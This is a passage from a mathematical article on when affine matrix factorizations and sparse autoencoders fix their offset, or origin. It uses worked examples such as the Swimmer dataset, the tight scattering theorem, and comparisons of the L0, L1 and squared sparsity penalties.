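In Swimmer, each of the four limbs has exactly one position in every image, so a separate share $u_q$ of the torso can be moved from the offset to each limb $q$. The offset becomes zero if the four shares add up to the whole torso. The shares can be equal, one limb can receive the whole torso, or different limbs can receive different pixels. However, all four positions of limb $q$ must gain the same $u_q$, because otherwise the torso would change when that limb moved.

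In *Ghostbusters*, de Fréin ran ordinary NMF on Swimmer and found the torso in all 16 limb pictures, with a strength that varied within and between them. Adding columns didn't separate it. Trades allow much of this variation, but the fit wasn't exact, so approximation error could also have contributed. De Fréin's own algorithm recovers a separate torso because the user resolves the trade in advance, by supplying a rule that removes anything present in every image from the other parts.

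Groups with a fixed total also occur inside neural networks. In an attention layer, each head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with weights that sum to 1, and the layer applies a linear map to each head's output and adds the results. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) uses this to propose that activations in the vision model DINOv2 are sums of points from several convex shapes, one per group. If we add $u$ to every vector in one group and subtract it from every vector in another, all the sums stay the same.

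The shapes are also ambiguous. *Into the Rabbit Hull* gives the example of a rectangle, which is the sum of a horizontal and a vertical segment. We can split the horizontal segment into two shorter ones in infinitely many ways without changing the rectangle. The paper's general proof has a gap, because it assumes that the difference between two suitable functions always describes a convex shape, but the rectangle still shows that the decomposition can be non-unique. The paper presents the proposed geometry as a working hypothesis, so the exact trade applies to real activations only as far as that hypothesis does.

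In the description from $(3,1)$, the codes of the four points sum to 0, 2, 2 and 2. We can make the sum constant by adding a third latent with the coefficient $2-z_1-z_2$ and a column of zeros. The codes become $(0,0,2)$, $(2,0,0)$, $(0,2,0)$ and $(1,1,0)$, which all sum to 2. Trades can then move the offset without changing these codes.

| Offset | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
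| (3, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (5, 1) | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| (3, 3) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |
| (0, 0) | (2.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 0.5) |

Dropping the zero column from the second row gives the original description from $(5,1)$, apart from column order. The two descriptions in the opening table therefore come from the same three latents, and each leaves out the one whose column is zero at its origin. Since $u$ can be any vector, a trade can put the offset anywhere in the plane.

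### Change of basis

Let $D$ have as many independent columns as the data have dimensions. Every point then has unique coordinates $y=D^{-1}x$, some of which may be negative. Let $m_j$ be the smallest value of coordinate $j$ over the data, which exists for any finite dataset. Setting

$$b=Dm,\qquad z=y-m$$

makes every code nonnegative, and $b+Dz=Dy=x$. The argument doesn't depend on which independent columns $D$ has. Nonnegativity alone therefore places no restriction on the basis.

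For the directions $(-1,0)$ and $(-1,1)$, the coordinates of the four points are $(-4,1)$, $(-6,1)$, $(-6,3)$ and $(-6,2)$. The smallest first and second coordinates are $-6$ and $1$, which give the offset $(5,1)$ and the codes in the opening table. The diagonal directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ also work, with offset $(2,2)$ and codes $(0,1)$, $(1,2)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$.

Without an offset, the choice is narrower. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* proves that an exact semi-NMF with no column beyond the rank exists only if all nonzero data points lie strictly on one side of a hyperplane through zero. This is unlikely when many points are scattered around zero. For ten points in random directions in the plane, the probability is about 2%. Even when such a factorization exists, it isn't unique, because a wider cone always fits around its cone, as Donoho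 and Stodden point out. But every such cone must contain the data while keeping its apex at zero, and a free offset removes that requirement.

With two columns, an offset $b$ is possible exactly when $x-b$ satisfies the half-space condition. This means that all the data, apart from any point at $b$ itself, must lie strictly on one side of some line through $b$. For the four points, $b$ can be anywhere outside the triangle or at one of its three corners. It cannot be in the interior or elsewhere on the edges, so neither the mean $(3.75,1.75)$ nor the data point $(4,2)$ can be the origin.

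The four changes are not independent of each other. Suppose that the data vary in $k$ dimensions and two exact descriptions each have $k$ independent columns. Differences between data points don't depend on the offset, and they span the same space as the columns of either dictionary. The two descriptions must therefore satisfy

$$D'=DQ,\qquad b'=b-Dc,\qquad z'=Q^{-1}(z+c)$$

for some invertible matrix $Q$ and vector $c$. Every difference between them is a change of basis combined with a shift. A flip is the special case where $Q$ reverses one column and $c_j=-M$. A trade that moves the offset isn't possible here, because a constant sum $a^{\top}z$ would confine the data to fewer than $k$ dimensions. Swimmer permits trades because it has 16 limb pictures but varies in only 12 dimensions, three for each limb.

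### Nonnegative dictionaries

Requiring a nonnegative dictionary rules out flips, because reversing a nonzero nonnegative column gives it a negative entry. It also rules out the description of the four points from $(5,1)$, because both directions in that description point to the left.

Requiring $D$ to be nonnegative still allows shifts, because they don't change $D$. In Laurberg and Hansen's model the offset must also be nonnegative, which limits how far it can move. From $(3,1)$, with the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, it can move back as far as zero. Trades are also still possible as long as both $D+ua^{\top}$ and $b-su$ stay nonnegative. This is why a nonnegative dictionary didn't keep the torso out of the limb pictures.

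Different nonnegative bases can give the same fit. The directions $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ with offset $(1,-1)$ describe the four points using the codes $(\tfrac23,\tfrac23)$, $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(1,1)$. Udell and colleagues' version of the model allows this offset, but Laurberg and Hansen's does not. Both versions allow the directions $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ with offset $(1,1)$, which describe the same points using the codes $(2,0)$, $(4,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(2,1)$.

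Affine NMF therefore has several solutions for these points, even if every latent must reach zero. Laurberg and colleagues remark that affine NMF can make the factorization unique when the data have a constant added to each row. The example shows that an explicit offset doesn't guarantee uniqueness, which also depends on how the data are spread.

### Dictionaries with more columns than dimensions

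Shifts, flips and trades still leave the fit unchanged when a signed dictionary has more columns than dimensions, because their derivations don't require independent columns. Changes of basis do too, since any dictionary that contains a basis can describe the data with the remaining coefficients at zero.

If the cone of $D$ is the whole space, a shift can move the offset anywhere, including inside the triangle, because for any new offset $b'$ we can write $b-b'=Dc$ with a nonnegative $c$. For example, if we add the column $(-1,-1)$ to the columns $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and shift by $c=(0,0,1)$, the offset moves from $(3,1)$ to $(4,2)$, and the codes become $(0,0,1)$, $(2,0,1)$, $(0,2,1)$ and $(1,1,1)$. The three columns sum to zero, so the last code can also be $(0,0,0)$.

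That last replacement changes a code without moving the offset, which is impossible when the columns are independent. Without independence, two exact factorizations can also have dictionaries that no invertible $Q$ relates. Laurberg and colleagues give a $4\times4$ matrix $R$ of rank 3 that factors exactly as $R$ times the identity and as the identity times $R$. No invertible $Q$ relates the two dictionaries, because $R$ has rank 3 and the identity has rank 4.

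Fixing the offset doesn't remove this freedom. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers data on a line, $x=av$, where $v$ has length 1 and $a$ can have either sign. It uses TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest latents, and sets all biases to zero. One exact dictionary consists of $v$ and $-v$. Another has two columns tilted away from $v$ by an angle $\theta$ in opposite directions, plus their negatives. When $a$ is positive, giving each tilted column the coefficient $a/(2\cos\theta)$ cancels their sideways parts and leaves $av$. When $a$ is negative, the negatives give $av$ with coefficients $-a/(2\cos\theta)$.

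Every angle between 0 and 90 degrees works, so there are infinitely many exact solutions if $k$ is at least 2. If the angles are large and the sideways directions differ, the columns of two such dictionaries can be almost perpendicular. An SAE could therefore have the right offset and reconstruct the data perfectly without recovering $v$ as a column.

The encoder restricts which changes an SAE can make. A trade doesn't change the codes, so the encoder can stay the same while the decoder and its bias change. If the decoder columns must have length 1, rescaling them and the corresponding encoder outputs restores that length. A shift or a flip is harder when a latent is zero for many different activations. Before the change, the encoder could produce any negative values for those activations, because ReLU turned them all into zero. Afterwards, it would have to produce the same positive value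 for all of them, which a linear function followed by ReLU generally can't do. Some offsets that fit equally well in a factorization therefore fit worse in an SAE.

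## Under what conditions do the data determine the factors and the offset?

An exact fit does not by itself determine the offset of an affine factorization. We also need to know how the codes are spread out, or have a criterion for choosing among exact fits. For NMF without an offset, two conditions on the codes largely determine the factors, but both fail once the model has an offset. Dorrell and colleagues add penalties on the codes and the weights, and prove exactly when minimizing these penalties recovers the sources behind the data. We can also use their theorem to work out where the origin lies.

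### Two conditions for ordinary NMF

With $m$ latents, each code is a point in the nonnegative orthant, the region of $m$-dimensional space where no coordinate is negative. Both conditions concern how much of the orthant the cone of the codes fills.

Separability requires that, for every latent, some data point uses only that latent. For example, if one latent represents noses in a collection of face photographs, some picture must contain only a nose. The cone of the codes is then the whole orthant. The data include every dictionary column, up to scale, so finding the dictionary only requires picking out the right data points.

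Sufficient scattering asks for less. The cone of the codes must contain the round cone

$$\mathcal{C}=\{v : \mathbf{1}^{\top}v \ge \sqrt{m-1}\,\lVert v\rVert\},$$

which Donoho and Stodden call an ice-cream cone. It touches each face of the orthant along a single ray. For the face where the last latent is zero, that ray goes through $(1,\dots,1,0)$, whose entries sum to $m-1$ and whose length is $\sqrt{m-1}$. A second requirement excludes borderline cases: no rotated or reflected copy of the orthant may contain all the codes, except the orthant itself.

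*Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (Vu Thanh, Gillis and Lecron, 2022) gives an example with three latents. The codes are $(1,\omega,0)$ and its reorderings, so each point uses one latent fully and another at strength $\omega$. The codes are separable at $\omega=0$ and remain sufficiently scattered for any $\omega$ below one half. The data therefore don't need to include points that use only one latent, but each latent must still be absent from at least $m-1$ points.

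Huang, Sidiropoulos and Swami proved that an exact NMF with no more columns than the rank of the data is unique if the codes and the rows of the dictionary are both sufficiently scattered. The condition on the dictionary is often harder to meet, because it means the dictionary must contain zeros too. In *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos (2017) remove this condition by choosing, among all exact fits with nonnegative codes, the one that minimizes $\det(D^{\top}D)$, with each latent's coefficients scaled to sum to 1 over the dataset. If the true codes are sufficiently scattered, this recovers any dictionary with independent columns, including one with negative entries.

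That result would be useful for activations if their offset were known, because we could subtract the offset and apply the theorem to what remains.

### Why a constant coefficient breaks both conditions

We can treat an unknown offset $b$ as one more dictionary column by extending each code $z$ to $[z;1]$ and the dictionary $D$ to $[D,\,b]$. The extended codes have $m+1$ coordinates, and the last one is 1 for every data point.

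Sufficient scattering now requires the cone of the extended codes to contain $(1,\dots,1,0)$. A combination of these codes with weights $\theta_i\ge0$ has last coordinate $\sum_i\theta_i$, which is zero only if every weight is zero, and then the combination is the zero vector. The cone therefore contains neither $(1,\dots,1,0)$ nor $(1,0,\dots,0)$, so sufficient scattering and separability both fail. More data can't help, since every new extended code also ends in 1.

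Donoho and Stodden proved that NMF is unique for image collections in which each position of each part has a pixel that no other position or part uses, and every combination of positions occurs. The Swimmer images would satisfy these conditions without the torso, which has the same coefficient in every image. Donoho and Stodden considered the torso a minor departure, but it is enough to make the factorization non-unique.

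Ordinary NMF is ambiguous in this case, as the exchange between the offset and the other columns showed. The determinant criterion doesn't solve the problem, because it can choose the wrong factors. For example, let $b=(1,1)$ and $d=(1,0)$, and take two data points with coefficients 0 and 1, which are $(1,1)$ and $(2,1)$. The criterion requires each row of coefficients to sum to 1, so the constant row becomes $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and its column becomes $(2,2)$.

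| Exact fit | Columns | $\det(D^{\top}D)$ |
|---|---|---|
| True direction and constant offset | (1, 0) and (2, 2) | 4 |
| Each data point as its own column | (2, 1) and (1, 1) | 1 |

The second fit wins, although it has mixed the offset into the direction.

If we fix the last coefficient at 1, as affine NMF does, the determinant of $[D,\,b]$ can't determine the offset. Adding any combination of the columns of $D$ to $b$ leaves the determinant unchanged, so it is the same before and after a shift or a flip. A criterion that determines $b$ has to depend on the size of the codes.

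### The tight scattering theorem

Dorrell and colleagues study such a criterion. They assume that $x=As$, where $s$ lists the values of the true sources and the columns of $A$ are independent. An autoencoder with one hidden layer has to reconstruct $x$ exactly from a nonnegative code:

$$z=W_{\text{in}}x+b_{\text{in}}\ge0,\qquad x=W_{\text{out}}z+b_{\text{out}}.$$

Among all weights and biases that manage this, it uses the ones that minimize

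$$\langle\lVert z\rVert^2\rangle+\lambda\left(\lVert W_{\text{in}}\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_{\text{out}}\rVert_F^2\right),$$

where $\langle\cdot\rangle$ is the average over the data. The columns of $W_{\text{out}}$ are the dictionary, and $b_{\text{out}}$ is the offset. Neither bias has a cost of its own.

The condition for recovery involves two matrices. Let $\bar s$ be the sources minus their means, $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, and $\mu_j$ the distance from the mean of source $j$ down to its lowest value. The first matrix is diagonal, with entries

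$$G_{jj}=\sqrt{\frac{\Sigma_{jj}+\mu_j^2+\lambda\left[(A^{\top}A)^{-1}\right]_{jj}}{\lambda\,[A^{\top}A]_{jj}}},$$

and the second is

$$F=\lambda\,G A^{\top}A\,G-\lambda(A^{\top}A)^{-1}-\Sigma.$$

(The paper calls the first matrix $D$, which here is the dictionary.) These definitions make the diagonal entries of $F$ equal to $\mu_j^2$. The matrix $F$ defines an ellipse, or an ellipsoid if there are more than two sources:

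$$E=\{v : v^{\top}F^{-1}v=1\}.$$

The sources are tightly scattered if the convex hull of the centered data points, in the space of the sources, contains $E$, and if the two touch only where $E$ reaches farthest along a source axis. The theorem says that the optimal autoencoder recovers the sources if and only if they are tightly scattered. Recovery means that every source has at least one latent and no latent mixes sources. Each active latent then has the form

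$$z_n=d_n\,(s_j-\min s_j)$$

for some source $j$ and some positive scale $d_n$.

Dorrell and colleagues describe this as the first necessary and sufficient condition for a form of semi-NMF. It applies directly to a finite dataset, without assuming a distribution. But it is stated in terms of the true sources and the true $A$, so we can't check it from the activations alone.

### Where the ellipse comes from

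Suppose a latent responds to the sources in the direction $w$. Its lowest value over the data should be zero, since anything higher would only add activity. It is therefore $w^{\top}\bar s$ minus the minimum of $w^{\top}\bar s$, and its average square is

$$w^{\top}\Sigma w+\left(\min_i w^{\top}\bar s_i\right)^2.$$

The first part is the latent's variance and the second is its squared mean. Rotating the whole code doesn't change the total variance or the penalties on the weights, but it usually changes the squared means.

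Now start from the best code in which each latent has one source, and add a faint extra latent of size $\varepsilon$ in the direction $w$. To leading order, the total cost changes by

$$\varepsilon^2\left[\left(\min_i w^{\top}\bar s_i\right)^2-w^{\top}Fw\right].$$

If this is negative for some $w$, a code with mixed latents has a lower objective value. It is never negative if the data extend at least as far as the ellipse in every direction, which the first half of tight scattering requires. This also explains why the theorem requires at least one more latent than there are sources.

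So far, the argument shows only that small changes don't improve the solution. To rule out large ones, Dorrell and colleagues rewrite the problem in terms of the dot products between the codes of different data points. The problem isn't convex in the weights, since swapping two latents gives an equally good solution, but the average of the two solutions generally fails. Swapping latents doesn't change the dot products, and the problem is convex in them, so a local optimum is also a global one.

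### Two rare sources

If the columns of $A$ are orthogonal, then $A^{\top}A$ and its inverse are diagonal. The entries of $F$ are then $\mu_j^2$ on the diagonal and $-\Sigma_{ij}$ off the diagonal, so $F$ does not depend on $\lambda$ or the lengths of the columns.

Take two independent sources that are each 1 for 10% of the data and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the mean of 0.1 turns the two values into 0.9 and −0.1. The covariance between the sources is zero and both values of $\mu_j$ are 0.1, so

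$$F=\begin{pmatrix}0.01&0\\0&0.01\end{pmatrix}.$$

This gives a circle of radius 0.1 around zero. All four combinations of the two sources occur, so the convex hull is the square from −0.1 to 0.9 in both directions. The circle fits inside the square and touches it at $(-0.1,0)$ and $(0,-0.1)$, which lie on the source axes. The autoencoder recovers both sources.

A signed version gives the opposite result. Suppose exactly one of the two sources is nonzero at a time, with value 1 or −1, and all four cases are equally common. The sources are uncorrelated and both values of $\mu_j$ are 1, so $E$ is a circle of radius 1. But the convex hull is a diamond with corners at $(\pm1,0)$ and $(0,\pm1)$, and its edges come within 0.71 of the center, so the circle doesn't fit inside it.

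The optimal code mixes these sources. If the columns of $A$ have length 1, we can replace the two sources with $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(s_1-s_2)/\sqrt2$ without changing the total variance or the weight costs. Before the offsets are added, each new latent has a minimum of −0.71 instead of −1, so the squared means add up to 1 instead of 2. The true sources here are sparser than the mixtures, but a squared cost doesn't favor sparse codes.

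### The sign convention and the origin

Dorrell and colleagues negate any source whose lowest value is farther from its mean than its highest value. Under the theorem, a negated source still counts as recovered, but the position of the origin depends on whether the source is negated.

In the formula for $z_n$, a latent is zero when its source, after any negation, is at its minimum. The origin is therefore the data vector that $A$ would produce if each source were at its minimum or maximum, whichever is closer to its mean. This vector need not occur in the data.

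For a source that is 1 in a fraction $p$ of the data and 0 otherwise, a latent of scale 1 has an average square of $p$ if it records presence and $1-p$ if it records absence. The criterion selects the smaller, which is presence when $p$ is below one half and absence when it is above. With two sources each active 10% of the time, the origin is the point where both are off. If one were active 90% of the time instead, the origin would include that source, and its latent would measure how much of it is missing.

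At $p=\tfrac12$ the two directions have the same penalty, and the offset isn't determined. We can represent the source with two latents, one for presence with scale $d_1$ and one for absence with scale $d_2$. All the penalties depend only on $d_1^2+d_2^2$, but changing the ratio between the scales moves the offset from one end of the source's range to the other. The source still counts as recovered under the theorem, because neither latent mixes it with another source.

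Apart from such ties, this criterion determines the offset. It places the latent's zero at an extreme of the observed data, regardless of the source's own zero, so a source that ranges from 2 to 5 gets a latent that is zero at 2 or at 5.

### Sources with overlapping directions

Many columns of an SAE's decoder point in similar directions, so assuming orthogonal columns is too optimistic. If two columns of $A$ are not orthogonal, the weight penalties favor codes that are aligned in a similar way. In simulations with two sources, Dorrell and colleagues found one dataset that the autoencoder recovers only when the columns are orthogonal, and another that it recovers only when they overlap by a suitable amount.

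For rare on/off sources, the size of this effect can be worked out from the expression for the cost of an extra latent. Suppose two sources are each active with probability $p<\tfrac12$, all four combinations occur, and the columns of $A$ have length 1 and cosine similarity $\rho$. As $\lambda$ becomes small, the off-diagonal entry of $F$ approaches $\rho p-\Sigma_{12}$. Checking every direction $w$ then gives

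$$-P(\text{2 off}\mid\text{1 on})<\rho<P(\text{2 on}\mid\text{1 on}).$$

With $p=0.1$, this gives the following limits.

| How often the second source is on when the first is on | Cosine similarities that allow recovery |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | −0.9 to 0.1 |
| 50% | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| 90% | −0.1 to 0.9 |

For independent sources, the upper limit is $p$, so two sources that are each active 1% of the time would need a cosine similarity below 0.01. Under this criterion, rarer sources have to be closer to perpendicular, unless their directions are opposed. A larger $\lambda$ narrows the range further.

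These limits come from the inequality in the proof. The set $E$ is an ellipse only if $F$ is positive definite. In the first row of the table, this holds only for cosines between −0.1 and 0.1. Below −0.1, $E$ is unbounded, but the inequality still holds, and the unmixed code is optimal by the same convexity argument.

### The distance from a sparse autoencoder

The autoencoder in the theorem resembles an SAE and has a bias in the same two places, but its encoder has no ReLU. The linear function $W_{\text{in}}x+b_{\text{in}}$ must itself be nonnegative on every data point, and each latent must be zero wherever its source is off. This is possible because there are no more sources than dimensions, whereas SAEs are meant for data with more sources than dimensions.

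The penalties also differ. An SAE's L1 or L0 penalty favors codes with few active latents, while the theorem's squared penalty led to the mixed code for the signed sources. The theorem also requires exact reconstruction, which an SAE does not, but this difference is smaller. Dorrell and colleagues prove a version that replaces the exact constraint with a squared error. Its condition has the same form, with a different $F$ and a diagonal matrix that must be computed numerically. In one of their examples, the autoencoder recovers two sources when the penalties on activity and weights are small and mixes them when the penalties are larger.

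Dorrell and colleagues include an SAE among the problems that become convex when written in terms of dot products. That version sums each latent's activity over the whole dataset and squares the sum. It generally needs at least as many latents as data points, whereas an SAE normally has far fewer latents than training activations. The recovery theorem doesn't cover the ReLU version, although they suspect that similar ideas extend to dictionary learning.

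For dictionary learning, Hu and Huang give a condition on how the codes, together with their sign changes, spread around a ball. The condition is sufficient for recovery, but they don't show that it is necessary. If a model treats the two signs of a code alike, nothing in the model favors putting the origin at one end of a source rather than the other.

### Codes that sum to one

Another way to make the factors identifiable is to require each code to sum to 1. Every data point is then a weighted average of the dictionary columns and lies in their convex hull. The hull is a simplex if the columns are the corners of a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent. Vu Thanh and colleagues call this model simplex-structured matrix factorization.

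An affine factorization of a finite dataset can take this form. We first scale the columns of $D$ up until no code sums to more than 1. Then

$$b+Dz=(1-\mathbf{1}^{\top}z)\,b+\sum_j z_j\,(b+d_j),$$

and the coefficients on the right are nonnegative and sum to 1. The corners are $b$ and the points $b+d_j$. The offset has become one corner among $m+1$.

If we now add a vector $c$ to every data point, we only have to add $c$ to every corner:

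$$X+c\mathbf{1}^{\top}=(W+c\mathbf{1}^{\top})H,$$

where $W$ contains the corners and $H$ the codes. The codes stay the same because their coefficients sum to 1. This makes the model indifferent to where the data lie relative to zero, which NMF is not. Subtracting 1 from movie ratings between 1 and 5, for instance, typically changes their NMF.

For nonnegative data, we can also obtain codes that sum to 1 by dividing each data point by its total. Qi and van der Heijden prove that the NMF of a matrix is unique exactly when the NMF of the normalized matrix is unique. With an offset, this division is less useful, because the coefficient of $b$ becomes 1 divided by the data point's total, which usually varies between data points.

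The sum constraint alone doesn't make the factors unique. Vu Thanh and colleagues show that we can always move the corners away from their average and pull the codes toward equal weights. The triangle with corners $(3,1)$, $(5,1)$ and $(3,3)$ contains the four points from the discussion of equivalent offsets. If we double each corner's distance from the average, the new corners are about $(2.3,0.3)$, $(6.3,0.3)$ and $(2.3,4.3)$. The code of $(3,1)$ changes from $(1,0,0)$ to $(\tfrac23,\tfrac16,\tfrac16)$, and the fit is still exact.

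The usual remedy is to choose the simplex with the smallest volume. If the true codes are sufficiently scattered and the corners are linearly independent, minimizing $\det(W^{\top}W)$ recovers the true corners. An offset no longer prevents this, because its coefficient $1-\mathbf{1}^{\top}z$ varies and can be zero for some data points.

This determinant can't be used on centered data, even though shifts don't affect the sum constraint. After centering, the corners weighted by the average code sum to zero, so they are linearly dependent and the determinant is zero for every choice of $W$. Computing the volume from the differences between one corner and each of the others avoids the problem.

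In the triangle, the smallest exact solution is the original one, because three of the data points are its corners. But any of the three corners can serve as the origin, each with its own pair of directions. The triangle is the same in every case, so its area doesn't determine which corner is the origin.

The usual definition of identifiability allows the columns to be reordered, which is correct for a model whose codes sum to 1. But if one column serves as the offset, exchanging it with another changes the origin and every direction, so identifiability in this sense does not determine which column is the offset.

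Minimum volume also suits data of a different shape than tight scattering does. Two independent on/off sources fill a square, as in the example with rare sources. The smallest triangles around a square have twice its area, and there are infinitely many of them. One has a corner where both sources are off and sides along the two source directions, but the volume criterion does not distinguish it from the others. The criterion of Dorrell and colleagues does recover these sources when their directions are orthogonal.

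### Bounds on the dictionary

Vu Thanh and colleagues avoid the volume penalty by bounding the corners. In bounded simplex-structured matrix factorization, each code sums to 1 and every entry of every corner lies between a lower and an upper bound for its row. The corners can then be interpreted in the same way as the data, such as images with valid brightness values or users with valid ratings.

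Let $\ell$ be the vector of lower bounds and $u$ the vector of upper bounds. Because the codes sum to 1,

$$\begin{pmatrix}X-\ell\mathbf{1}^{\top}\\u\mathbf{1}^{\top}-X\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}W-\ell\mathbf{1}^{\top}\\u\mathbf{1}^{\top}-W\end{pmatrix}H.$$

Everything in this equation is nonnegative, so it is an ordinary NMF. The uniqueness theorem therefore applies if the codes and the rows of the stacked dictionary are sufficiently scattered. The stacked dictionary has a zero wherever an entry of $W$ equals either bound, so a corner's entries at the upper bound can help determine the solution, as can those at the lower bound.

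One example is a 6-by-6 matrix with two different exact NMFs, both with three columns. One of them, the original, has dictionary entries of 0, 2 and 3. When the factorizations are scaled so that the codes sum to 1 and the original dictionary stays between 0 and 3, the alternative needs dictionary entries as large as 3.75. Bounds of 0 and 3 therefore exclude the alternative, and the theorem shows that the original is then the only solution.

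If the bounds are unknown, they suggest using the smallest and largest values in each row of the data. These are the tightest bounds consistent with the data, and using them makes entries of $W$ more likely to equal a bound. Ratings are a natural application because many users give the lowest or highest score. Language model activations have no comparable limits, and there is no obvious reason why a dictionary column would equal the smallest or largest observed value in many coordinates at once.

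Shifting the data doesn't change the codes if the bounds shift by the same amount. Vu Thanh and colleagues use this to speed up their algorithm by subtracting the overall mean from every entry. Centering the data this way can allow larger gradient steps, and it leaves the set of optimal codes unchanged. On the MovieLens ratings, a basic algorithm with centered data reached a test error of 0.91, compared with 0.94 for their accelerated algorithm on the original data.

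The bounds determine the corners but don't distinguish one from another, so the origin remains a matter of choice. Constraining the codes instead of the dictionary also leaves the origin undetermined. In a model by Tatli and Erdogan, the codes lie in a known shape and the criterion maximizes the volume they fill. If that shape is a box with every coefficient between 0 and 1, and we add a free offset, replacing $z_j$ by $1-z_j$ keeps the codes in the box and leaves their volume unchanged.

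## Which offset does a sparsity penalty prefer?

Constraints such as nonnegative codes or a simplex of minimum volume can leave several offsets that fit the data equally well. A penalty on the codes usually favors one of them, because the codes represent how far each data point is from the offset. L0, L1 and squared penalties measure that distance differently, so they can favor different offsets for the same data.

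### One feature

Suppose a feature whose direction is the unit vector $v$ is on in a fraction $p$ of the data and off in the rest, so each point is either $v$ or zero. Let the offset be $tv$, with $t$ between 0 and 1, and let the dictionary contain both $v$ and $-v$. For every $t$, the fit is exact if the code has $1-t$ on $v$ when the feature is on and $t$ on $-v$ when it is off.

| Penalty | Average cost | Best $t$ |
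|---|---|---|
| L1 | $p(1-t)+(1-p)t$ | 0 if $p<\tfrac12$, 1 if $p>\tfrac12$ |
| L0 | $p$ at $t=0$, $1-p$ at $t=1$, and 1 in between | 0 if $p<\tfrac12$, 1 if $p>\tfrac12$ |
| Squared | $p(1-t)^2+(1-p)t^2$ | $p$ |

The L1 penalty is linear in $t$, so its minimum is at one end. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) writes the average L0 penalty as the sum of the latents' probabilities of being active, and between the two ends one latent or the other is always active. Both penalties are therefore lowest when the offset is at the more frequent state. The squared penalty is lowest when the offset is at the mean, where no data point has a zero code. For a feature that is on 10% of the time, moving the offset from the off state to the mean lowers the squared penalty only from 0.1 to 0.09, but raises the L1 penalty from 0.1 to 0.18 and the L0 penalty from 0.1 to 1.

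In general, the L1 penalty puts the offset at the median of a feature's values, L0 at the mode and the squared penalty at the mean. The median and the mode coincide for an on/off feature, but not always for one with several levels. If a feature is 0 in 40% of the data and 1, 2 or 3 in 20% each, L0 puts the offset at 0, L1 at 1 and the squared penalty at 1.2. L1 therefore places the origin at the feature's weakest active level, and a latent pointing opposite to the feature switches on when the feature is absent.

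*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* proves a version of this for L1 and any data on a line. However many latents are available, two with opposite directions are enough for an optimal code. One is enough when the penalty is small and more than half of the points share the lowest value (or, by symmetry, the highest). A linear function followed by ReLU can produce these optimal codes, so the result also covers an ordinary SAE. In a simulation with ten latents, only two ended up active.

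### Why column length matters

These comparisons assume columns of length 1. In one of the two exact descriptions of the points $(3,1)$, $(5,1)$, $(3,3)$ and $(4,2)$, the offset is $(5,1)$ and one column is $(-1,1)$, which has length $\sqrt2$. Scaling that column to length 1 multiplies its coefficients by $\sqrt2$.

| Origin | L1, columns as first written | L1, columns of length 1 | Nonzero coefficients | Squared, columns of length 1 |
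|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 6 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| (5, 1) | 5 | $2+3\sqrt2\approx 6.24$ | 3 | 14 |

When the columns have length 1, the L1 penalty is lower with offset $(3,1)$ and the L0 penalty is lower with $(5,1)$. With the original columns, L1 is also lower with $(5,1)$, but only because one column happens to be longer. Comparing origins by L1 is therefore meaningless unless something controls the column lengths.

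One remedy is to return every column to length 1 after each training step. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, note that this has to be coordinated carefully with the optimizer. The other remedy is to let the lengths vary and include them in the penalty:

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j\lVert d_j\rVert.$$

Doubling a column and halving its coefficient now changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) adopted this norm-weighted L1 penalty for training SAEs and called it probably the most important change from the team's earlier method. For analysis, the team rescales the trained SAE's columns to length 1 and adjusts the encoder to match, leaving the decoder bias unchanged. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* proves that the two remedies have the same optimal solutions up to scale, so they also favor the same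 origin.

### Groups with exactly one active feature

Now take a group of $K$ features of which exactly one is active in every data point, with coefficient 1. Feature $k$ has direction $d_k$ and is active in a fraction $p_k$ of the data. As with the torso in Swimmer, a trade can add any vector $c$ to the offset and subtract it from every column in the group. The codes don't change, so a penalty on raw codes is the same for every $c$. The column lengths do change, and the average norm-weighted L1 cost is

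$$\sum_k p_k\lVert d_k-c\rVert.$$

The $c$ that minimizes this is the weighted geometric median of the directions, the point with the smallest weighted average distance to them. Squaring the distances would give the mean instead. The L0 penalty is 1 for almost every $c$, since each data point uses one latent. But if $c=d_k$, that feature's column becomes zero, so the feature needs no latent and the penalty falls to $1-p_k$. The L0 penalty is therefore smallest when the offset equals the direction of the most frequent feature in the group.

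We can picture the geometric median as a balance of forces. Each member pulls the offset toward itself with strength $p_k$, regardless of distance. The offset stays at a member if the combined pull of the others is at most that member's $p_k$, so under L1 any member present in at least half the data becomes the origin. If the directions are orthogonal and equally long, the others' pulls partly cancel, and a smaller share is enough. If the other members are also equally common, the threshold is 46% for a group of three and approaches 41% for large groups.

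Below the threshold, the L1 and L0 penalties are lowest at different offsets. For three equally common orthogonal features of length 1, the average L1 penalty is 0.82 with the offset at the center of the group and 0.94 with the offset at any one feature. The average L0 penalty is 1 at the center and 0.67 at a feature. The L1 solution needs three latents, and its origin is a blend of the three features that never occurs in the data.

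The same would happen in Swimmer if the dictionary could have negative entries. L1 would then move the average of each limb's four positions into the offset, making the origin a torso with sixteen faint limbs. The penalty per image would fall from $4\sqrt6\approx9.8$ to $4\sqrt{4.5}\approx8.5$. Nonnegative dictionaries rule this out, because subtracting the average from a limb picture leaves negative pixels. Laurberg and Hansen's clean torso therefore depended on the nonnegativity constraint as well as the penalty.

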